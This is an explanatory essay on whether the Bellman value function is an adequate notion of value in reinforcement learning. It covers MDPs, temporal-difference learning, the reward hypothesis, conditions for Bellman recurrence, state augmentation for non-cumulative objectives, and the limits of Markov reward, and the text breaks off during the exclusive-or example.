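# Is the Bellman value function still an adequate notion of value in reinforcement learning?

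## What the value function is and how it unified reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to act well over time. The agent may be a program that plays Go, a controller for a robotic hand or a model of a rat in a maze. Each time the agent acts, its situation changes and it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The designer chooses the reward and leaves the agent to learn the behaviour. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as specifying "what the agent should want" rather than exactly what it should do.

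A reward covers only one moment, but most interesting decisions have later effects. An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would never sacrifice a chess piece or sit through a training course. Researchers therefore define value as the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes estimating value functions as part of almost every reinforcement learning algorithm.

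"Value" is a technical term here. People also have values, the things they consider important, such as fairness or safety. A large part of the dispute about the value function is over how much it has to do with those values.

### The definitions

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state is enough to predict the future, regardless of how the agent got there. A single photograph of a ball in flight is not a Markov state because it does not show which way the ball is moving, though two photographs taken in quick succession come much closer.

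A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A policy can also depend on the whole history, but Ding notes that in an MDP with fixed Markov transitions and rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

The return is the total reward along one course of events, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by $\gamma$:

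$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. If no single reward exceeds $R_{max}$, no return can exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Because chance enters through the environment, and sometimes through the policy, the same starting point can lead to different returns. Value is the average over them. The state-value function gives the expected return from a state under a policy, and the action-value function gives the expected return after a particular first action:

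$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; s_t = s;\ \pi\,\big] \qquad\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a;\ \pi\,\big]$$

The Bellman equation follows from one observation about the return: everything after the first reward is itself a return, starting one step later, so $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Taking expectations on both sides, for a policy that picks one action per state, gives

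$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. These equations evaluate a policy that somebody has already fixed. To find the best policy, one puts a maximum over actions in place of the policy's choice, which gives the Bellman optimality equations:

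$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning. It looks up the action with the highest number and takes it.

MIT's *Value Functions* lecture notes prove that the optimality equation has exactly one solution when the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most $d$ in any state, putting each into the right-hand side of the equation gives results that differ by at most $\gamma d$. The rewards are the same for both and cancel, the maximum cannot widen the gap, and the discount shrinks it. Repeating the step from any starting guess therefore drives the error towards zero. Two different solutions cannot exist, because the step would have to shrink the gap between them while leaving both unchanged.

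### A worked example

Suppose an unskilled worker can either earn 1 per step forever or spend one unpaid step on training and earn 2 per step from then on. The discount factor is 0.9.

The recursion gives the value of the unskilled job without summing the series $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$. After one step of unskilled work, the worker is back in the same state. If $x$ is the value of staying in that job, then $x = 1 + 0.9x$, so $x = 10$. Similarly, if $y$ is the value of staying in the skilled job, then $y = 2 + 0.9y$, so $y = 20$. Training pays 0 now and leads to a state worth 20 one step later, so it is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

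Training now is worth 18, and never training is worth 10. The worker could also train later, after one more step of work, or two, or fifty. One comparison rules out all of these delays, because working now and behaving optimally afterwards is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$. This is less than 18, so the worker should train at once.

A computer can reach the same answer by value iteration, which starts with a guess of zero for every state and applies the optimality equation repeatedly. After the first sweep, the unskilled state has a value of 1 and the skilled state a value of 2. On the second sweep, working still beats training, 1.9 to 1.8. On the third, training leads by 3.42 to 2.71, because the skilled state's value now includes a second step of the higher wage. The values then rise towards 18 and 20, with the error shrinking by a tenth on each sweep, and after fifty sweeps they are within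 about 0.1.

Which choice is better depends on the discount factor. For a general $\gamma$, staying is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and training is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so training is better only if $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the same worker with the same wages should stay. The equation does not determine which discount factor is right, so the designer has to supply it along with the rewards.

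### From planning to learning, and on to psychology

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the recursion in the 1950s and set it out in his book *Dynamic Programming* (1957). He looked for a policy, a rule that gives the best decision in whatever situation arises, rather than for the best sequence of decisions. He relied on what he named the principle of optimality, which holds that whatever the first state and decision were, the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state that results.

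This greatly reduces the computation needed. A problem with 20 states and 2 actions has $2^{20}$, or about a million, policies that always pick the same action in a given state. One sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $20^2 \times 2 = 800$ operations.

Mathematicians are still generalising the recursion. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) extends it from sequences of states to networks of causes and effects. Bellman's version is the special case in which the states form a single sequence in time and each state's contribution does not depend on later states.

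Dynamic programming, though, needs a model that gives every transition probability and reward in advance, which a robot or an animal seldom has. Supervised learning, in which a system copies correct answers, does not easily fill the gap, because nobody can label a move as correct when its consequences arrive fifty moves later. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins say that delayed consequences make such tasks hard for supervised methods.

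The step from planning to learning came with Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, which treats prediction from experience with a system that the learner only partly knows. A conventional learner waits for the final outcome and corrects its prediction against that. A temporal-difference (TD) learner corrects each prediction against the next one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

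Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and the bracket is the TD error, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation minus the left, with one observed transition in place of the average over all possible transitions. Suppose the worker from the example believes that the unskilled state is worth 10 and the skilled state 20, and then takes the course. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$. With a step size of one half, the estimate for the unskilled state rises to 14, even though the reward for taking the course was 0.

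Programmers had been using methods of this kind for years. Sutton lists Arthur Samuel's checkers player, John Holland's "bucket brigade" and his own Adaptive Heuristic Critic, and says the methods had been poorly understood. He proved that they converge in special cases, and argued that for most real prediction problems they predict more accurately than conventional methods and need less memory and less peak computation.

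*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) explains the gain in accuracy. For example, two episodes may pass through the same state X, one starting at A and ending with a reward of 1, the other starting at B and ending with a reward of −1. Without discounting, a learner that averages whole episodes values A at 1 and B at −1. A TD learner that goes over both episodes until its estimates settle values X at 0, and therefore A and B at 0 as well. In effect, it also counts the two paths that neither episode took, from A to −1 and from B to 1. Merging paths this way is sound if X is a Markov state, because what happens after X then doesn't depend on how the agent got there. It does harm when a learner wrongly treats different states as alike, and Greydanus and Olah show that TD learning then amplifies the mistake far more than averaging whole episodes does.

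Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. It applies the same correction to action values, and takes its target from the optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Because of the maximum, the agent can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one, such as one that explores by trying random actions. It needs no model of the environment. However, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so taking the maximum tends to overestimate value. Greydanus and Olah illustrate this with a gambler who plays a hundred slot machines, wins the jackpot on one, and concludes that the casino is worth a jackpot.

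Actor-critic methods use a learned value function, the critic, to train a separate policy, the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the learning rule makes that action more likely. In the training-course example, an error of +8 would make the worker more inclined to sign up for courses, although the course paid nothing. Raw returns could also train the actor, but they are noisy because each return also reflects the luck of everything that happened later.

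Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed temporal-difference learning as a model of classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food. Barto et al. (1990) later treated this model of animal behaviour as a computational method for engineering problems.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague took the idea from engineering back to biology, arguing in *Science* that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a TD error. In recordings from monkeys, the neurons fired at an unexpected drop of juice. Once the animals had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and their activity dipped if the juice failed to come. The TD error behaves in the same way. This interpretation became standard, though later experiments have complicated it. In a 2021 talk listed under *value functions* on World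 Wide, the neuroscientist Luke Coddington said that dopamine researchers had tested reward prediction errors extensively but given little thought to alternatives.

By about 2000, planners, learning programs and a theory of the brain all relied on the Bellman equation. Planners solve it exactly from a model, learning programs sample it one transition at a time, and neuroscientists look for its error term in the firing of cells. Value functions are appealing in practice because they "convert delayed consequences into learnable predictions" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A result about the equation, such as a proof of convergence, could help all three groups, and that probably did as much to unify the field as any agreement about what agents are for.

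### The reward hypothesis

None of this requires a view about what goals are. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis supplied that view separately. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward that the agent receives, where "scalar" means a single number rather than a list of scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the statement to Sutton in 2004, while conference slides by Bowling and colleagues credit it jointly to Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis also appears in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto.

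Bowling and colleagues combine the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. David Silver, Sutton and others went further in 2021 with the claim that "reward is enough", meaning that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, establishes that they mean a reward expressed as a single number and disputes that such a reward is enough.

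Sutton's own statement is more modest than it may look, because the words "can be well thought of" leave room for interpretation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis as a dogma but concedes that it hardly deserves the name, because it was originally meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis did in economics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues interpret them as a ranking of possible histories and work out the axioms a ranking must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

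### Three separate claims

People arguing about the value function often conflate three claims that can be true or false independently: that it is a good computational tool, that expected return is the right definition of a goal, and that value functions describe what people value. In the job example, an economist might use the recursion to get 18, deny that discounted wages are the right goal for a career, and have no opinion on whether any worker's brain represents that number.

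We can judge whether value is a good tool by comparing algorithms. The main alternatives to value-based methods are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the return. Some modellers of behaviour prefer them because an agent can then choose actions without representing any action values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods still need value for learning, even where they do not need it for acting. But even if an algorithm that used no value estimates outperformed all the others, the agent could still be maximising expected return, and the definition of the goal would not change.

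The claim about goals is the reward hypothesis, and no benchmark result can establish it. A goal that a reasonable person could hold and that no reward captures would count against it. It also matters whose goal is meant. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it, and most engineering deals with the latter. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) adds that reinforcement learning researchers use the word "goal" in several ways, and that equating it with the maximisation of return is limiting in the study of human or animal motivation.

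Evidence on what people value has to come from psychology and neuroscience, with some help from philosophy. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, because he finds the ordinary concept of preference insufficient for the purpose. Bowling and colleagues build their whole account of goals on preferences, so an argument that supports one of these claims may not support the other. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha more tentatively offers the reward hypothesis as a prompt for people to reflect on their own internal reward systems.

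It is not even clear what in a person would serve as the reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) starts from the requirement that a reward provide the signal the brain learns from, which calls for something fairly simple. Yet reinforcement learning theory also makes reward what the agent tries to maximise, and few people would accept a simple bodily signal as the whole aim of their lives. He proposes separating the two roles and treating reward signals as evidence about what is valuable, roughly as sight is evidence about an object's shape. He presented the proposal in May 2026 at a meeting of philosophers and computer scientists. The meeting's announcement, UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, lists the interpretation of reward among the field's underexamined commitments.

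Critics argue that the Bellman value function is too narrow for what people now want to use it for. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that no scalar Markov reward can express certain natural kinds of task, including multi-objective and risk-averse tasks. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising reward is not enough for an agent that has no Markov state to begin with. In a seminar summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Tom Ringstrom dismissed value functions as "scorecards" that compress rich information about where and when things happen into a single number.

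## The conditions under which a Bellman equation holds

The one-line derivation of the Bellman equation relied on three facts. The next state depended only on the current state and action. The return split into a first reward and a remainder. The agent could average over the future one step at a time and add the first reward afterwards. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, generalise these facts into conditions and prove that a Bellman equation follows whenever all of them hold. Their analysis helps to find what goes wrong when a goal does not fit the value function and to judge whether it can be fixed.

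### Dynamics, score and aggregation

A decision problem in this analysis has three ingredients. The dynamics $\mathbf{P}_\pi$ give the probability of each trajectory, meaning each complete sequence of states and actions, under a policy $\pi$. The score $\mathbf{J}$ rates a trajectory as a whole. The aggregation $\mathbf{F}$ turns the range of possible scores, with their probabilities, into one number. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

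$$\mathbf{F}\big[\,\mathbf{J}(H)\,;\ H \sim \mathbf{P}_{\pi}\big]$$

where $H$ is the random trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $\mathbf{J}$ is the discounted sum of rewards and $\mathbf{F}$ is the expectation. The formula also allows $\mathbf{J}$ to be the lowest reward along the way, or $\mathbf{F}$ to be the worst case. Such generality makes computation hopeless, because evaluating one policy means scoring every trajectory. Even with only two possible outcomes per step, twenty steps produce about a million trajectories.

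Condition D concerns the dynamics. Some summary $\phi_D$ of the history $h_t$ must predict the next state $s'$ after any action $a$ as well as the full history does:

$$\Pr(s' \mid h_t, a) = K\big(s' \mid \phi_D(h_t), a\big)$$

Here $K$ gives the next state's probabilities from only the summary and the action. The agent must also update the summary using only the old summary, its latest action and the new state. In an MDP, the summary is the current state. If the transition probabilities change over time, the summary must also include the time. If the agent cannot observe the state, the summary can be its beliefs about the state, updated by Bayes' rule.

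Condition R concerns the score, which must break up into local scores $\ell$, one per step. An operation $\oplus$ combines them, and the grouping must not matter:

$$\mathbf{J}(h) = \bigoplus_{\tau \ge 0} \ell\big(\phi_R(h_\tau), a_\tau, s_{\tau+1}\big)$$

Each local score can depend on the past only through an updatable summary $\phi_R$, which may differ from $\phi_D$. For discounted rewards, $\oplus$ is addition and $\phi_R$ tracks the current discount $\gamma^t$. If a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office, the reward depends on both its position and whether it has been to the kitchen, which one extra bit of memory can record. Reward machines, small automata that record progress on a task, supply such bits, and Rosas and colleagues treat them as a way to restore Condition R.

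Condition A requires the aggregation to fit with both of the others, and it has two parts. Under A1, aggregating over the whole future at once must give the same result as aggregating over the later steps first and then over the next step. If $Y$ is the outcome of the next step, $Z$ is the final outcome, and $\mathbf{F}[Z \mid Y]$ is the aggregate of $Z$ once $Y$ is known, then

$$\mathbf{F}[Z] = \mathbf{F}\big[\,\mathbf{F}[Z \mid Y]\,\big]$$

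Under A2, it must be possible to take a score $u$ that is already certain out of the aggregation. Some operation $\odot$ must satisfy

$$\mathbf{F}[\,u \oplus Y\,] = u \odot \mathbf{F}[Y]$$

for every $u$ and every uncertain remainder $Y$. Expectation passes both tests when scores add up. A probability-weighted average of averages is the overall average, and a certain 3 raises any average by 3.

Now join the two summaries into one state $z$, and let $z'$ be its updated version after the next step. Theorem 1 of Rosas and colleagues is that if D, R and A all hold, the value of any policy that acts on $z$ satisfies

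$$V_{\pi}(z) = \mathbf{F}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot|z)}\Big[\mathbf{F}_{S \sim K(\cdot|z,A)}\big[\,\ell(z,A,S) \odot V_{\pi}(z')\,\big]\Big]$$

In the proof, Condition R first separates the first local score from the score of everything later. Condition D and A1 then allow the agent to aggregate over the later steps first. Finally, A2 takes the first local score out of that inner aggregation, leaving the value of $z'$ inside.

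To recover the ordinary equation, take $\mathbf{F}$ to be the expectation, $\oplus$ and $\odot$ to be addition, and the local score to be $\gamma^t r(s,a)$. The factor $\gamma^t$ multiplies every term and cancels, which leaves

$$V_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma V_{\pi}(S')\,\big]$$

For the optimality equation, Theorem 2 also requires that some policy attain the optimal value and that $\mathbf{F}$ and $\odot$ be monotonic, which means that improving the later part never makes the whole worse. Without monotonicity, the agent could not optimise its later decisions separately and then keep them when optimising the earlier ones.

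Both theorems show only that their conditions are sufficient for a Bellman equation. A condition that fails for one choice of summary may hold for another, so showing that no equation exists takes a separate argument.

### When the mean is not enough

For a chemist who tests a hundred compounds and develops only the best one, the natural score is the largest single reward rather than the sum. This score satisfies Condition R, with $\oplus$ as the maximum, because the largest reward in a sequence is the larger of the first reward and the largest of the rest.

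The problem comes from combining the maximum with an average. A sure reward of 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 both have a mean of 5, so they are equally good for an agent that has received nothing yet. But if the agent has already received a 5, its best reward is still 5 after the sure reward, while after the coin flip it is 5 or 10, which is 7.5 on average. A2 requires an operation $\odot$ that computes the right value from the 5 already received and the mean of the remainder. Both inputs are 5 in each case, but the outputs must be 5 and 7.5, so no such operation exists.

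*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Quah and Quek made this mistake in 2006. They proposed a value function for the expected maximum reward but swapped the expectation and the maximum, so in effect they optimised the maximum of the expected rewards. That objective would rate the coin flip at 5 for an agent that already has a 5.

The repair is to add the running maximum $m$ to the state. Adding a summary of the past in this way is called state augmentation. If $W(s,m)$ is the expected final maximum under the best policy, then

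$$W(s,m) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,W(s', \max(m,r))\,\big]$$

with $W = m$ at the end. The problem also becomes an ordinary MDP if the agent receives only the improvement, $\max(m,r) - m$, as its reward at each step. Starting from 0, the improvements add up to the final maximum. With a 5 in hand, the sure 5 pays nothing more, while the coin flip pays an extra 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. That gives totals of 5 and 7.5.

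In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a range of objectives that are not sums. They prove that a policy earns the same return in the original problem and in the converted one, so the convergence proofs for Q-learning still apply. When rewards are discounted, *To the Max* (2024) divides the running maximum by the discount so far. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 5 from ten steps ago enters the state as about 14.3, because a new reward has to be that large to beat the old one after discounting.

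### Predicting more than one number

The running maximum is a memory of the past. It is also possible to leave the state alone and have the agent predict more about the future. Tang and colleagues keep both the states and the rewards as they are and replace the value with a statistic $\tau$, which may consist of several numbers. The designer chooses what the statistic is at the end of a trajectory, an update rule $\triangleright$ that adds one reward to it, and a function "post" that turns the finished statistic into a value. Without chance, this gives

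$$\tau_{\pi}(s) = r_{\pi}(s) \triangleright \tau_{\pi}(s') \qquad\quad V_{\pi}(s) = \mathrm{post}\big(\tau_{\pi}(s)\big)$$

For the mean reward, the statistic is a count of the rewards and their total. If the rewards are 3, 6 and 0, the recursion starts from (0, 0) at the end and works backwards through (1, 0), (2, 6) and (3, 9). Dividing 9 by 3 gives the mean. Adding a sum of squares to the statistic also gives the variance, and therefore the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. The equation has a unique solution when the update rule shrinks differences between guesses, by much the same argument as for the ordinary Bellman equation.

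Evaluating a policy in this way is easier than finding the best one. Suppose policies are ranked by mean reward, and in some state the agent can either take a single reward of 5 and stop or collect ten rewards that total 45. From that state onwards, stopping has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. But if the agent received a reward of 0 one step earlier, the means over the whole trajectory are 2.5 for stopping and about 4.1 for continuing, so continuing is better. No single policy is best from both starting points. The optimality theorem of Tang and colleagues assumes that some policy is best from every state, but there may be no such policy when the ranking is by mean reward. This is the failure of monotonicity that Theorem 2 excludes, and it occurs here even though the example is deterministic.

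Randomness adds the problem shown by the coin flip, because the expectation of an aggregate generally differs from the aggregate of the expectations. Tang and colleagues extend their recursion to probability distributions over the statistic, but leave a full study of this case to future work.

Tang and colleagues found that the choice of aggregation changed how agents behaved in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Agents trained on the discounted sum came down smoothly. Those trained on the minimum reward descended cautiously, and those trained on the maximum fired their thrusters aggressively and risked hard landings. When the variance was subtracted from the sum, the lander hovered until the episode ended, because good and bad landings both bring extreme rewards, which increase the variance. A badly chosen aggregation can therefore produce unwanted behavior, just as a badly chosen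 reward can, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the designer this additional choice to make.

They also trained agents to divide a portfolio among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. Over five random seeds, their method reached a mean Sharpe ratio of 1.12 (standard deviation 0.92) in the test period, compared with 0.48 (0.79) for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 (1.22) for an older approximation that turns the ratio into step-by-step rewards. The gap of 0.64 between the top two is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that their method performs better. Since the conversion by Nägele and colleagues preserves the return of every policy, any real gap would probably reflect how easily the agents learn rather than a flaw in the converted goal.

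Sometimes the larger prediction is unavoidable. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, study rewards that shrink with repetition, as when a second ice cream gives less pleasure than the first. If $n(s,t)$ counts the visits to a state so far, the reward there is

$$r_\lambda(s,t) = \lambda^{n(s,t)}\, r(s)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Take a forager who has just picked a bramble bush worth 10, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and time for one more. To a newcomer, this bush and its untouched neighbour are both worth 10. To the forager, they are worth 5 and 10. As with the coin flip, two futures have the same value and different worth. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that, with more than one state, no Bellman equation can be built from the value function and the immediate reward alone.

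The missing information is how much of the future value comes from returning to the same place. They supply it with the λ representation, $\Phi(s,x)$, which is the expected discounted number of visits to $x$ starting from $s$, where each repeat visit counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one before. It has a recursion of its own:

$$\Phi(s,x) = \begin{cases} 1 + \gamma\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(s',x)] & \text{if } s = x \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(s',x)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

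The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward. For a forager who stays at the bush forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the recursion is $\Phi = 1 + 0.45\,\Phi$, so $\Phi$ is about 1.82 and the bush is worth about 18.2, compared with 100 if the reward did not diminish.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the representation in a maze of four rooms with three reward sites, all with a true $\lambda$ of 0.5. Agents that assumed 0.5 collected the most reward. Those that assumed 1 stayed too long at depleted sites, as animals often do, and those that assumed 0 left too early. However, the representation covers only future visits and treats every site as if the agent had never been there, so an agent that returns to a partly depleted site also needs a memory of its earlier visits.

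### The price of augmentation

Memory enlarges the state space by an amount that depends on what the agent has to remember. In the earlier problem with 20 states and 2 actions, a sweep of value iteration took about 800 operations. If the agent also tracks a running maximum with 11 possible levels, there are 220 augmented states and a sweep takes up to 96,800 operations, which is still trivial. But recording whether the agent has visited each of the 20 states zero, one, two or three times requires $4^{20}$ combinations, or about a trillion. The λ representation has only 400 entries, one for each pair of states, but it stores none of the agent's history.

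Augmenting the state can also slow learning, because temporal-difference learning gains accuracy when different paths meet in the same state. If the state includes a running maximum, two paths that reach the same place with different maxima end in different states. The Bellman equation does not generalise between those states, though a neural network may.

The best policy now also depends on the past. If the sure 5 in the earlier example becomes a sure 6, an agent with nothing in hand should take the 6, since the coin flip is worth only 5 to it. An agent with a 5 in hand should flip the coin, which is worth 7.5 to it. Two agents in the same place with the same options should therefore act differently, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. An observer who knows only where an agent is and what it can do also cannot check whether it chose well.

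A short summary of the past is often enough. Nägele and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the extra information to stay constant in size, and they report that it was small and constant for every objective they considered. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with objectives modelled on how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. It proves that any policy, however it uses the past, has an equivalent that uses only the current state and the reward accumulated so far. At each step, the equivalent policy gives each pair of state and accumulated reward the same probability as the original policy does.

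### Moving the difficulty elsewhere

Rosas and colleagues also describe repairs that change the score or the probabilities instead of the state. These rest on three "dualities", each of which trades one ingredient of the problem against another. The dualities were already known, but Rosas and colleagues derive all three from a single construction.

Assessment duality means that an agent can change the aggregation instead of the scores. For example, rather than averaging the square roots of the scores, it can keep the original scores and use an aggregation that averages their square roots and then squares the result. Both methods rank all policies the same way. The second gives the coin flip between 0 and 10 the same value as a certain 2.5.

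Representation duality expresses a change in how outcomes are aggregated as a change in the dynamics. For example, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is an ordinary average under altered probabilities that put all the weight on that tenth. But the altered probabilities depend on which outcomes are worst, and therefore on the policy, so a designer cannot fix them in advance and then solve an ordinary MDP.

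Under object duality, a change in an agent's probabilities can be offset by a change in its scores. Suppose an agent gives a 50% probability to a prize it scores at 3, and scores getting no prize at 0. It can behave exactly like an agent that gives the prize a probability of 80% and scores it at 0.75, provided that the second agent's other probabilities and scores differ from the first's by the same formula. An observer therefore cannot infer an agent's values, in the everyday sense, from its choices without already knowing its beliefs.

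### No equation on this state, or no equation at all

A proof that a goal has no Bellman equation may apply only to the original state. The expected best reward, for example, has a Bellman equation once one extra number is added to the state. Rosas and colleagues point out that Condition D is trivial if the summary may be the entire history, because every random process is Markov when its state is its complete past. For a task of limited length, an agent that maximises an expectation can satisfy Condition R just as trivially, by scoring every step at 0 and giving the finished trajectory its full score at the end. Any score then has a Bellman equation, but the equation is of little use because different histories never lead to the same state, so the recursion has to visit every history. In practice, it matters whether a compact summary exists and how the agent can find it. Harutyunyan and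 colleagues argue that reward maximisation does not explain how to find one.

Suppose an agent maximises the expected median of the rewards along a trajectory. Tang and colleagues note that a program cannot compute a median exactly in one pass with a fixed amount of memory, so their method does not cover this objective. A Bellman equation still holds if the state is the full history, but that state grows with every step.

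Suppose instead that the score is an ordinary total and the agent wants the highest median score. With probability 1/3, it will reach a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 6 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. If it does not reach the choice, it receives 9 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. At the choice, the gamble is better than the sure 5 because its median is 6. At the start, however, a plan to gamble has a total probability of 5/9 of getting nothing, so its median is 0. A plan to take the sure 5 has only a 4/9 probability of getting nothing, and its median is 5. The best plan at the start is therefore to take the sure 5, but the agent will prefer the gamble if it reaches the choice.

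Remembering more of the past cannot fix this, because the gamble is penalised for the chance of getting nothing in the branch that did not happen, and the history of the branch that did happen contains nothing further to record. A1 fails because aggregating in stages gives a different answer from aggregating all at once. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, when the number of steps is finite and there is no discounting, dynamic programming can optimise only generalised means exactly, even with methods that track the whole distribution of returns. A generalised mean is calculated by transforming the returns, averaging them, and then reversing the transformation.

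An agent can still optimize a goal such as the median total reward indirectly. The probability that the total reaches a fixed threshold is an expectation, so it has a Bellman equation once the state includes the running total. Solving this for one threshold after another gives the highest median any policy can achieve. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) takes a similar approach to the average of the worst outcomes, using a Bellman equation that has a unique solution once the state includes one extra real number. In both cases the recursion solves a substitute problem for a given threshold, and a separate search finds the right threshold.

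## Tasks that no reward on states can express

The previous section covered how to find a recursion that computes a given score for outcomes. Designers more often start with an idea of good behaviour and have to find rewards that produce it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* whether such rewards always exist if they must be Markov, meaning that they can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

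### Three ways to define a task

Defining a task by its best policy leaves out how bad the other policies are. In a textbook example, a robot on a grid has to reach a flag and avoid a fire. "Reach the flag as fast as possible" does not distinguish a robot that never leaves its starting square from one that walks into the fire, since both fail.

Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories can capture an instruction such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty". Rankings may leave some pairs uncompared.

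Abel and colleagues consider three definitions of what it means for a reward to express a task, and prove that for each one, some tasks have no Markov reward. In the first, the task is a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same value from the starting state, and every other policy must have a lower one. The second lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the third, the task is a ranking of policies or trajectories, and the policies' values or the trajectories' returns must follow that ranking.

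### The exclusive-or task

Suppose a program picks the music in a café, jazz or classical, each morning and each evening. The owner wants the evening to differ from the morning and does not mind which kind comes first. The program's state is just the time of day, so it has four deterministic policies: JC, CJ, JJ and CC, where the first letter is the morning's music. Only JC and CJ are acceptable. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or" because jazz must play in exactly one of the two sessions.

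Let $m$ be the total discounted weight of all mornings and $e$ that of all evenings. If the program starts in the morning, $m = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots$ and $e = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots$ The music does not affect the time of day, so $m$ and $e$ are the same for every policy. Writing $R(M,J)$ for the reward for jazz in the morning, and so on, the four values are

$$V(JC) = m\,R(M,J) + e\,R(E,C) \qquad V(CJ) = m\,R(M,C) + e\,R(E,J)$$

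$$V(JJ) = m\,R(M,J) + e\,R(E,J) \qquad V(CC) = m\,R(M,C) + e\,R(E,C)$$

The two values in the first line contain the same four terms as the two in the second, so

$$V(JC) + V(CJ) = V(JJ) + V(CC)$$

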